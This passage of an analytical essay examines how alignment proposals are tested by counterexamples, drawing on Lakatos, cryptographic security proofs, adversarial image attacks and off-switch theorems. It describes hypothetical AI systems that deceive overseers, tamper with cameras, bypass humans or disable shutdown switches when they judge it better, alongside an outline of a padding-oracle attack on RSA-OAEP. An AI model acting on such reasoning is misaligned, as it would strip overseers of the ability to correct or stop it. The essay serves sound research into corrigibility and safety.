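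In other situations, most of the possible results are bad, but nothing is searching for a failure. Shlegeris puts gradient descent, the process that trains a neural network, in this category. It doesn't search for dangerous models, so whether one could pass training matters less than how common such models are. If half the models that training might find were aligned, developers would have about an even chance of getting an aligned one.

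These are the two reasons Shlegeris had confused, and both apply to the AI that guards the diamond. If the AI's search can find a plan to tamper with the camera, and that plan produces the video people like best, the AI will choose it, however unusual it is. But nothing searches for a reporter that will deceive people. If training could produce any of 1,000 reporters with equal probability, and ten of them are human simulators, the chance of getting a simulator is 1%. Breaker can refute a worst-case claim by describing one simulator, but to predict what training will do, we need to know how common simulators are.

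Mary Phuong suggested separating the question of when to expect things to go badly from the question of when to concentrate on cases where they do. Most of Shlegeris's other reasons concern the second question. Researchers may assume the worst because a solution that works under harsh conditions will also work under easier ones. Cryptographers do this when they assume someone is reading every message. Researchers designing a form of adversarial training sometimes assume they have no tools for examining the inside of a model. They don't believe this, but they want a method that doesn't depend on such tools. If the method fails under that assumption, it might still work when the tools are available.

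Another reason is to work where effort makes the most difference. Shlegeris imagines that the probability of catastrophe, p, falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same small advance therefore does about 25 times as much good when p is 50%. On this model, someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should work on situations that are worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it nearly certain should work on situations that are better than they expect. A counterexample chosen for this reason is not evidence of how likely the failure is.

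Shlegeris also notes that many improbable failures can add up. He doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the data labelers and corrupt the training data, but he thinks there are probably 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). A long list of such scenarios is therefore a reason to worry about the proposal, even though any one of them is weak evidence against it. He adds, crediting Ryan Greenblatt, that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. This is a reason to be less confident in general, but it doesn't make any particular scenario more likely.

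### Turner's objection and Demski's coins

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made the most direct criticism of the method in the discussion of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He feared that players would give up on rewarding a model for approaching a diamond because Breaker warned that the model might come to care about the reward process instead of the diamond.

Turner conjectured that a model first trained to imitate people would know about training in general but not represent its own training in detail. The first rewards would then strengthen its concept of a diamond, leaving little opportunity for a desire for reward to develop. He allowed that this argument might be wrong but thought researchers could check it, for instance by looking inside the model for the concepts that influence its early decisions and seeing which ones the rewards reinforce.

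Breaker's story does refute the claim that reward training works everywhere in W. Turner argued that experiments might show that we are in a part of W where it does work. Demski replied that the rules allow for this, because if Breaker identifies a testable assumption, Builder can test it as the next move. But he admitted to a bias against such experiments. He doubted that results from current systems would apply to far more capable ones, and compared the problem to judging the landscape beyond a hill by looking only at the near side. Turner agreed that the game could be productive if people played it as Demski described, and said he had been criticising the way he remembered people playing it.

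Demski and Turner still disagreed about the diamond. Demski suggested that a sufficiently large network might contain the unwanted motive by chance, alongside the wanted one, before the rewards began, so training would have to distinguish between them. Turner answered that this argument would work against any loss function, even a perfect one. An argument that general has the same problem as the number x + 1. Unless someone can turn it into an impossibility proof, it gives developers no reason to prefer one loss function to another. Demski thought developers will need loss functions that examine the inside of a network, not just its outputs. Those would at least give developers a different kind of algorithm to try.

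Demski doesn't think Breaker should always win with an improbable counterexample. Suppose Builder claims that at least one of ten fair coins will land heads, and Breaker replies that they might all land tails. Under a worst-case rule, Breaker wins, and the same reply would win if there were a billion coins. Ten coins all land tails on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trials, which may be too often if the result is a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the chance is one in 2 to the power of a billion, a number with about 300 million digits, so Builder can safely ignore it.

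Builder could instead claim that some algorithm fails with probability at most δ. If δ is 1%, all ten coins landing tails doesn't refute the claim, but if δ is 0.01%, it does. This assumes that the coins land independently. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that every coin has tails on both sides, the chance of all tails is at least one in a million, even with a billion coins. Breaker would do better to attack the independence assumption than to point out that an unlucky run is possible. Likewise, adding more safety checks to an AI may achieve little if a single kind of failure would defeat them all.

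The probabilistic claim is more useful to someone deciding whether to build a system, but it is harder to refute. Breaker has to show that the counterexamples have a total probability above δ, and there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to the situations in W. Demski accepts that safety arguments will have to include probabilities, since certainty is virtually impossible. He still wants those arguments to state their assumptions exactly, because humanity may get only one chance with a sufficiently powerful AI.

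### When nobody can find a failure story

Refuting a worst-case claim doesn't show that the proposal is likely to fail. ARC acknowledged this when it announced its contest, saying that situations like those in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". Suppose a method of training reporters fails only if the predictor reasons in a particular way, and there is a 2% chance that it does. The worst-case claim is false, but the method has a 98% chance of working. A developer might still reject it if failure would be catastrophic, but that decision depends on the 2% figure, which the counterexample doesn't provide.

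The absence of a failure story also leaves a lot of room for doubt. Suppose critics begin 90% confident that a proposal has a flaw, and would find an existing flaw 80% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls only to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 64%.

The answer depends heavily on how good the critics are, which is hard to estimate because nobody can count the flaws they have missed.

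Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety. At best, he expects some convincing arguments and several years in which people try to find a plausible failure story and can't. Even then, he thinks experiments could reveal unanticipated failures, and the remaining practical work would far exceed the theoretical work already done.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how this standard compares with others and listed five standards. The least demanding is met by any story about how a scheme works. The most demanding requires an explicit argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. Kokotajlo placed Christiano's method in the middle. Christiano described the most demanding standard as a further step that researchers could take after searching for a while without finding a failure story. They could ask why such stories seem impossible and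 try to write an argument that there can't be any. Critics could then attack the argument's premises, even if they couldn't think of a failure story.

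## Have other fields turned stories of failure into definitions?

To argue that no failure story is possible, researchers would first have to define failure exactly. Christiano hasn't done so, but he believes he is groping towards a precise problem. In *My research methodology*, he cites cryptography as a precedent. People there began by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and these stories gradually turned into definitions that cryptographers could prove theorems about.

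Such a theorem can be correct and still be inadequate for the people who rely on it, if the definition leaves out something they cared about. Lakatos had a term for this.

### Lakatos's two kinds of falsifier

In his posthumous paper *A Renaissance of Empiricism in the Recent Philosophy of Mathematics?*, Lakatos treated the axioms of a mathematical theory as conjectures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, true axioms have only true consequences, but true consequences don't guarantee that the axioms are true. A false consequence means that at least one axiom is false, so consequences can count against axioms much as observations count against a scientific theory.

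A logical falsifier is a contradiction inside the theory. Early set theory had one because it allowed a set for every property, and so allowed the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set is a member of itself if and only if it isn't.

A heuristic falsifier is an informal result showing that a formal theory fails to capture what it was meant to capture. Suppose someone writes axioms for the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, … and includes the axiom that every number is one more than some other number. This creates no contradiction, since the axiom is true of the integers, which include negative numbers. But everyone knows that counting starts somewhere, so the axioms don't describe the counting numbers.

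Lakatos considered a heuristic falsifier weaker than a contradiction. *The Quasi-Empirical Epistemology of Mathematics* (Shi, 2022) quotes his concession that it "only suggests a falsification – and suggestions can be ignored". He regarded the falsifier as a rival hypothesis, so mathematicians have to choose between the formal theory and the informal one. Sometimes they have no informal theory to choose. Lakatos thought formal group theory had replaced its informal predecessor so quickly that a heuristic falsifier for it was inconceivable.

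Shi argues that mathematics has no heuristic falsifiers, because mathematicians can revise their intuitions instead. When Karl Weierstrass and others defined the real numbers, their definition implied that an unbroken curve could have no definite slope at any point. This seemed disastrous, but mathematicians kept the definition and got used to the curves. Shi's point is a good one about pure mathematics, but it doesn't help a bank whose encryption meets the formal definition of security while a thief reads its customers' messages, because revising the bank's idea of privacy won't stop the thief.

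Philosophers and historians also dispute what can serve as a falsifier in mathematics. The historian Teun Koetsier objected that Lakatos never found anything in mathematics that plays the role of an observation. Shaffer (2015) replies in *Lakatos' Quasi-empiricism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* that imaginary objects, such as the solids in the classroom dialogue, play that role. If Shaffer is right, having an imaginary AI doesn't by itself disqualify a failure story. People still have to agree on what the imaginary AI would do, and cryptographers found a way to reach that kind of agreement about imaginary attackers.

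### How cryptographers defined learning a secret

An attacker may be able to learn what an encrypted message says without decrypting it, for example if a stockbroker's message is always either "buy" or "sell". The obvious definition of secure encryption, that an attacker can't recover the message from its encrypted form, is therefore too weak. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stronger requirement, semantic security. It requires that anything an attacker can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form, they could have worked out almost as well knowing only the message's length.

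This is equivalent to saying that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance in the following game:

1. A referee creates a pair of keys and publishes one of them, which anyone can use to encrypt messages. The other, which decrypts them, stays secret.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The referee tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
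4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is |P(correct guess) − ½|. As the key length k grows, this advantage must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/k, such as 1/k³.

One game covers many stories about leaks. Suppose an attacker can use an encrypted number to guess whether the original was odd or even, and is right 60% of the time in either case. The attacker can choose one odd and one even number in step 2 and win 60% of the games. If the leak concerned the first digit instead, the attacker would choose two numbers with different first digits. Nobody has to list the possible leaks in advance, because each one gives the attacker a way to win.

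The game also rules out every public-key scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public rule might be to cube a number and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. If "buy" is 2 and "sell" is 5, "buy" becomes 8 and "sell" becomes 26, because 125 = 3 × 33 + 26. The attacker can use the public rule to encrypt both messages and see which result matches the encrypted message they were given. They win every time without finding the secret key. To prevent this, encryption has to include randomness, so that the same message can be encrypted in many different ways.

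### A proof with a missing step

An attacker may have opportunities that this game leaves out. For instance, a server might decrypt whatever people send it and react to what it finds. Exploiting that server doesn't refute a theorem that covers only attackers without access to one. Currie makes a similar distinction about the picture frame. Once the teacher has added his condition, the frame no longer contradicts Euler's formula, but it does show how little the improved claim tells us about ring-shaped solids. *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?* describes this milder kind of counterexample as revealing a lack of generality or explanatory power.

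Cryptographers responded by giving the attacker more power in the game. In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker may ask the referee to decrypt any encrypted text except the one whose contents they have to guess, both before and after receiving that one.

In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP, a way of preparing a message before encrypting it with a function such as RSA. Let f be a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of the secret key can reverse. Let G and H be hash functions, which turn their input into a jumble of bits, and let ⊕ stand for combining two strings of bits so that a 1 in the second string flips the corresponding bit of the first. The sender adds a row of zeros to the message m, picks a random string r, and computes

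s = (m followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r),

t = r ⊕ H(s).

The encrypted text is f(s, t). The recipient reverses f, uses s to recover r from t, uses r to recover m from s, and rejects the text if the zeros are missing.

Bellare and Rogaway proved that anyone who produces a valid encrypted text from scratch must already know the message inside it. An attacker would therefore seem to learn nothing from the referee's decryptions. They claimed that OAEP was secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks, but they didn't prove that this followed or make clear whether the attacker could keep requesting decryptions after receiving the encrypted text whose message it had to guess. RSA with OAEP became an international standard, and most people believed that its security had been proved.

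The missing step concerns an attacker who might be able to alter someone else's encrypted text into another valid one without knowing what either contains. Shoup (2000), in *OAEP Reconsidered*, pointed out this gap and proved that no standard "black box" argument could fill it. Such an argument would turn any successful attack on OAEP into a way of reversing f, without using any special features of f.

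His counterexample is a function that leaves s visible and hides only t, so that f(s, t) = (s, g(t)). It is still hard to reverse, because nobody can recover t from g(t). But suppose anyone who has g(t) can also compute g(t ⊕ d) for any d they choose. The attacker can then change the message by flipping some bits of s, which gives s′. To keep r the same, they replace g(t) with g(t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(s′)), which they can compute because they see both s and s′. The result is a valid encrypted text containing the altered message. The referee has no reason to refuse it, so the attacker gets it decrypted, undoes the change and reads the original.

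Shoup described a hypothetical setting in which such a function exists. He didn't need to find one in use, because the original argument was supposed to work for every f that is hard to reverse. His function is about as imaginary as the AI in a failure story, but he specified every property the attack depends on, so other cryptographers could check each line of his argument.

The repair is a clear case of lemma-incorporation. Shoup's function is hard to reverse as a whole but reveals s, so cryptographers added the condition that even s must be hard to recover. With that condition, OAEP is secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks if G and H behave like perfectly random functions. RSA meets the condition if it is hard to reverse at all, because anyone who could recover s could then recover the rest. The standard had therefore been sound, but not for the reason people gave. The new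 proof guarantees less security for a key of a given length, because it turns a fast attack on OAEP into only a much slower way of reversing RSA. Shoup also made a Builder's response, changing the scheme instead of the claim about it. His modified scheme, OAEP+, has its own proof.

Real hash functions are published programs, so they aren't perfectly random. In *Instantiability of RSA-OAEP under Chosen-Plaintext Attack*, Kiltz, O'Neill and Smith (2011) replaced the assumption of perfect randomness with explicit assumptions about RSA and the hash functions. But their result covers only the original guessing game, where the attacker is less realistic because they can't get anything decrypted.

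### An attack from outside the definition

None of these proofs covered everything a real computer might reveal. Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* showed how to recover a message encrypted with the standardised version of the scheme. ritter.vg's *Beyond Padding Oracle* (2011) explains that the attack relies on a small piece of information in the error messages.

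In the standard, the number that comes out of RSA decryption should be small enough to begin with a byte of zeros. If it isn't, the software reports an error. If the number is small enough but the text fails a later check, the software may report a different error. An attacker who can tell the two errors apart learns whether the hidden number is below a certain threshold. The attacker can also alter the encrypted text to multiply the hidden number by a chosen factor, then see whether the new number is below the threshold. Each answer cuts the range of possible numbers roughly in half. The attack takes a little over log₂ n queries, where n is the public number that RSA divides by, so a 1,024-bit n takes slightly more than 1,024 queries.

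In the formal game, the referee gives the same reply to every invalid text, so Manger's attack doesn't contradict the theorem. The attack is a heuristic falsifier of the claim that software using the scheme keeps messages secret. The natural remedy is to make all the errors look identical, including in how long they take to appear, so that the software behaves more like the referee. The definition of security was still useful because it let programmers see exactly which of its conditions their software had broken.

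### A definition made of pixels

Researchers who study image classifiers have had a definition of this kind for years, but it has worked less well. In a well-known example from 2014, a classifier correctly labelled a picture of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to notice. To turn such stories into a definition, researchers had to replace "too faint to notice" with something measurable, usually a limit on how much each pixel may change.

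Write x for an image, y for its correct label and xᵢ for the brightness of one colour at one point, on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier F is robust on x if

F(x′) = y for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every i.

An image classifier is robust on a photograph if changing each pixel value by at most ε never makes it give the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, ε is usually 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A single counterexample refutes a claim of robustness, just as it would refute the claim that an alignment scheme works in every situation of a given class. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by comparing the pixels and running the classifier.

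Showing that no counterexamples exist is much harder. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values, each of which can take up to 17 levels. This allows up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of one photograph. Researchers can't check them all, so they look for a harmful change by following the gradient, which indicates how the classifier's output responds to a slight change in each pixel. When this search failed, they often concluded that their defence worked.

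Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless, for instance by rounding pixel values so that a slight change had no effect until it had a large one. The harmful images still existed, but the usual gradient-based search couldn't find them. By searching with smooth approximations of the awkward steps, the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. They kept to the limits each defence's designers had set, so nobody could dismiss the counterexamples as monsters. Some other defences come with a proof that no permitted change affects the answer, which protects them against a better search but not against a flaw in the definition.

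The definition excludes some changes that people would consider harmless, such as shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which can alter many values by far more than 8. It also allows some changes that people notice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a classifier that kept the correct label on about 74% of CIFAR-10 images under a standard set of attacks. They predicted that with larger models and more data, this figure would level off near 90%. They then showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%.

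The reason was that some of the altered images no longer looked like what their labels said. If the attack has made a cat look like a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" agrees with people but is marked wrong. To get a perfect score, a classifier would have to disagree with people about such images, which Bartoldson and colleagues call invalid. Errors on these images refute the claim that the classifier is robust in the defined sense, but not the claim that it classifies images roughly as people do.

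The human study was small, so the 90% figure is rough. Even so, invalid images can't explain the gap of about 16 percentage points between people and the best classifier. *MeanSparse*, another paper from 2024, reported a score of about 75%. In 2025, Rando, Carlini and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress had been slow even on this toy problem. They thought the corresponding problems for language models were worse, partly because researchers had defined them less clearly. For example, there is no equivalent of the 8 out of 255 limit for how far someone may reword a request.

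### Is there a comparable test for misalignment?

Cryptographers were able to define "learning something about a secret", though it sounds about as vague as "deceiving someone". They could do so because the referee tosses the coin and therefore knows the right answer, however the attacker guesses. They also had an obvious baseline, since an attacker who has learned nothing is right half the time.

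Christiano's second example is zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without teaching them anything else. Here too, researchers worked with an intuitive idea of "learning" before they had a formal one. They settled on a definition that again uses a comparison, in which someone learns nothing from a conversation if they could have written a convincing imitation of it on their own.

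We can try to design a similar game for the diamond in the vault. A referee tosses a coin, and either leaves the diamond alone or secretly replaces it with a fake and tampers with the camera. The reporter then says whether the diamond is there. The referee knows the answer, so scoring is easy. But this is close to Builder's idea of having a person operate the vault, and Breaker's reply still applies, because a human referee can't set up tampering that no person would think of. In cryptography, the referee doesn't need to know anything about the attacker's methods, because the coin toss settles who has won.

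People can stipulate the truth in a formal model. In the Alignment Research Center's test case, the predictor is a network of variables. One variable can stand for the diamond's location, and a reporter is right if its answer matches that variable. Someone could prove a theorem about such reporters, and a critic could then produce a heuristic falsifier by describing a predictor in which no variable corresponds to what people mean by "the diamond".

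Even a perfect test for wrong answers wouldn't be a test for strategic deception, let alone for resistance to correction. A system that made honest mistakes would fail it, and a system that misled people by carefully choosing what to tell them could pass. Like the pixel limit, a definition based on wrong answers would therefore count some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones.

Christiano attributes the lack of a definition partly to how few people have worked on alignment in this way. He also suspects that theorists leave the informal stage quickly because they prefer problems that are easy to formalise, and that academics tend to choose tractable ones. He may be right, but if theorists avoid problems that are hard to define, the well-known successes will come from problems that could be defined fairly quickly, which weakens the precedent. Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security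 only six years after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography. The definition also described a property of short programs whose every step they could write down.

Resistance to correction looks easier to define than deception. People can observe whether a machine lets its operators switch it off, and there is already a theorem about when it would.

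## What does a theorem about switching off a machine leave open to refutation?

The theorem is about a game between a human and a robot that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They were worried that a machine with a fixed goal might resist being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so while it is off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. They proposed instead a robot that tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

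The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is u. It can:

1. act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene, which is worth u;
2. switch itself off, which is worth 0; or
3. tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead (u) or switches it off (0).

The robot doesn't know u, but it has a probability for each possible value. The human knows u and is rational, so they allow the action if u is positive and switch the robot off if it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(u, 0), the larger of u and 0. This is never less than u and never less than 0, so the same is true of the averages:

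E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is therefore always at least as good, and strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

Suppose u is +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. On average, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, because the human stops the action when it would be harmful.

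The proof is short and correct. People tend to remember it as the informal claim that a machine will let us switch it off if it is uncertain about what we want. Critics have looked for cases where that claim fails.

### When the human makes mistakes

Let the human make the wrong decision with probability e, whatever u is. Waiting is then worth

1.8(1 − e) − 0.8e = 1.8 − 2.6e.

With e = 0.2 this is 1.28, so the robot still waits. With e = 0.4 it is 0.76, so the robot acts at once, which is worth 1.0. It stops waiting once the error rate exceeds about 31%. The robot is equally uncertain about u in both cases, so the example refutes the informal claim but not the theorem, which assumes a rational human. It also shows that this assumption matters.

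Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They replaced the assumption of perfect rationality with a weaker condition, much as Lakatos's teacher did by lemma-incorporation. In their second theorem, the human allows the action with probability

π(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)),

so mistakes are rarer when more is at stake, and a larger β means more mistakes. If β = 1 in the example above, the human wrongly stops the good action about 5% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one about 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 1.62. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is best exactly when

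σ²E[π′(u)] > |μ|P(C).

Here π′(u) is how quickly the chance of approval rises with u, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours waiting, but a robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) presents a version in which the human communicates preferences that the robot uses to estimate u. It proves that, if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. This is compatible with the case where e = 0.4, since a necessary condition need not be sufficient.

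Even if the human is perfectly rational, a robot that can mishear may act without asking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The robot treats all values of the hotel to her between −10 and 90 as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the robot mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. An error rate of just over 1.2% is enough to make the robot book without asking.

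Neth also argues that the robot may not value information as the theorem requires. If it is designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, it may avoid evidence that could mislead it. It may also reasonably doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

The original game is also restricted, as its designers pointed out, because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about u. Suppose the human errs 20% of the time, but the robot could learn u exactly from a database if it had more time. The robot would do better to disable the switch, consult the database and then decide, which is worth 1.8, than to wait for the human's decision, which is worth 1.28. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists the absence of such alternatives among the conditions of the result.

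### When the robot has the wrong idea of what people value

Ryan Carey, who later tested quantilizers, found a more serious problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a robot that learns what a person values while helping them, but starts with a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, and an incorrigible system is one that resists correction.)

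In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, but the robot assigns equal probability to each value. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky route at 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the human advises. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ = 1, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average result. The other cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human can expect a loss whatever they do.

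Adding a shutdown button on the risky route, with shutdown worth 0, doesn't help. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and treats the human's instructions as evidence about it. But it expects carrying on to be worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so no instruction can make it stop.

The theorem is still true, because it assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about what the human might value. Carey's example shows what happens when that assumption is false, and it refutes the informal claim about uncertainty. In Lakatos's terms, the example is a heuristic falsifier, since it shows that the theorem fails to capture something people expected from an off switch. Adding the condition "the robot's model of human values contains no serious error" would repair the informal claim but exclude the cases that matter most, because people want an off switch largely for situations where the designers have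 made a serious error.

Carey tried several other repairs:

- If the robot has a built-in rule to obey shutdown orders, the human can recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a way around the place where the button works, the faulty robot will take it. It believes that only a human mistake could lead to a shutdown order, and it would rather avoid the risk.
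- If shutting down earns a large reward, the faulty robot stops when asked, but so does the working one, and nobody gets anything useful done.
- If shutting down is worth exactly as much to the robot as continuing, it won't pay to avoid the button. But it will avoid the button for a trivial gain, for instance if it can use the button's parts for something else.

He concluded that designers should look for a small shutdown module that they can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thought this was feasible but didn't have a design.

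*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a related objection, that the off-switch result only applies to a system already trying to maximise a human's utility. Getting a system to do that is itself an unsolved problem. A lemma in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a robot that is trying may not be able to learn the person's goal from their ordinary behaviour. Suppose two goals seem equally likely to the robot. The true goal has one best action, and the other goal has two equally good ones, including that action. A rational person with the true goal takes the shared action, but this raises the robot's probability for the true goal only to 1/(1 + ½), or two-thirds.

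### When the robot and the human see different things

In the original game, the human knows u. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see only part of the situation. In one example, a robot has some code that is supposed to delete a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system they have, and the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

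| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. With version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so they refuse. With version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they agree. The average over both versions is 1.

The robot does best by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The robot therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though the human is rational and they share the same goal.

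This example also leaves the original theorem intact. It refutes both the informal claim and the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. But the failure is stranger than Carey's, because the human is better off on average when the robot doesn't ask. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs may not include everything people care about, in which case a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise them could still be a concern.

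They also proved a more general theorem, which doesn't require the human to know everything. If the robot's observations add nothing to what the human's observations reveal about the situation, there is an optimal strategy in which the robot always waits. The same is true if the robot can tell the human everything it has observed.

Giving the human more information can make the robot wait less often. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human knows only the first digit, the robot should always wait, and the average payoff is 1. If the human knows the full version number, the robot should run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. So designers can't assume that nearly meeting the theorem's condition will produce a robot that nearly always waits.

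### Can designers reward acceptance directly?

Later proposals rely less on uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes their usual aim as a machine that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, and otherwise pursues its goals effectively.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward of the ordinary kind can guarantee all of this in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the machine can replace its rewards with a large constant, while shutting down earns it nothing. Nayebi then divides the machine's goal into five parts, giving the most weight to waiting for human approval and the least to the ordinary task. The other three parts reward the machine for keeping the switch usable, telling the truth and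 avoiding irreversible effects.

Suppose we change the earlier example so that the robot gets 4 points for waiting and loses 4 for acting at once. If the human errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth 4 + 0.76 = 4.76 and acting is worth −4 + 1.0 = −3. The robot now waits even though the human is unreliable, and it would wait even if it were certain about u. Nayebi's theorem therefore avoids the counterexamples based on human mistakes and private information.

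The result is less surprising than the original one, since the machine waits mainly because it values waiting most. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine is beneficial. Nayebi proves that a machine can accept correction and still do harm on average, for instance if people keep approving harmful actions. To rule this out, he assumes that people always refuse when their information suggests that shutdown would be better.

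In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses the more unusual idea of making shutdown an AI's main goal. The AI would then have no reason to resist being switched off. But it might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stayed off, so a machine that seeks shutdown isn't necessarily safe to switch off.

Elliott Thornley has proposed a machine with no preference between runs of different lengths, so that it gains nothing by prolonging its operation. Suppose it could collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a longer one. It would choose each length half the time and collect 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary machine would collect 100. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to this loss of performance, which has no upper limit. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the method treats even a tiny chance of continuing after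 a shutdown command as a certainty.

### Theorems that predict resistance

Thornley also proved a theorem in the opposite direction, about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or prevent people from pressing it. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, it will reliably prevent people from pressing the button.

Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes the assumption that the agent cares only about results, not whether it interfered with the button. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to disobeying their request to shut down. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that future systems will ignore such requests. But Carey's faulty robot shows that a request may not help if the agent has misunderstood what people value.

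Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move to other states, some of which it can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of those states turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. With nine such states, shutdown would be the best choice under at most about one in ten of the possible reward functions.

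Thorstad's counterexample is a model that has learned not to steal a pet garden snake. The model is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never come across one. Training gives it concepts such as theft that apply to new cases, so the reward functions that fit its training aren't all equally likely. This refutes the assumption that they are, but not the theorem. It also doesn't show that models will generalise correctly to shutdown requests, which has to be tested by experiment.

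### Can anyone check the conditions in a trained system?

Some conditions are fairly easy to check. Developers can estimate how often people make mistakes by testing them on decisions with known correct answers. They would also need to know the machine's estimate of that error rate, since its choice depends on that estimate.

Carey's condition is much harder to check. His correct and faulty reward functions both assign the risky route a value of 2 when θ = 0, so a test would reveal the error only if it included cases where θ = 1. With a real system, nobody has a complete list of the cases that could reveal an error. To check the condition in Garber and colleagues' theorem, people would have to show that the machine knows nothing relevant that they don't, which is at least as hard as getting an honest report about the diamond in the vault.

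Developers can partly check Nayebi's conditions. If a machine really has five separate goals, they can confirm by arithmetic that waiting has enough weight. But the machine has to learn to measure each goal. In the version of his theorem for a single decision, the probability of failure is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, and C depends on the weights. The learning error is the largest error in any possible history, but developers can measure errors only in the histories they test. A version for longer interactions uses an average error instead, but an average over test cases may not hold for very different cases. Nayebi acknowledges that data coverage and generalisation remain a challenge.

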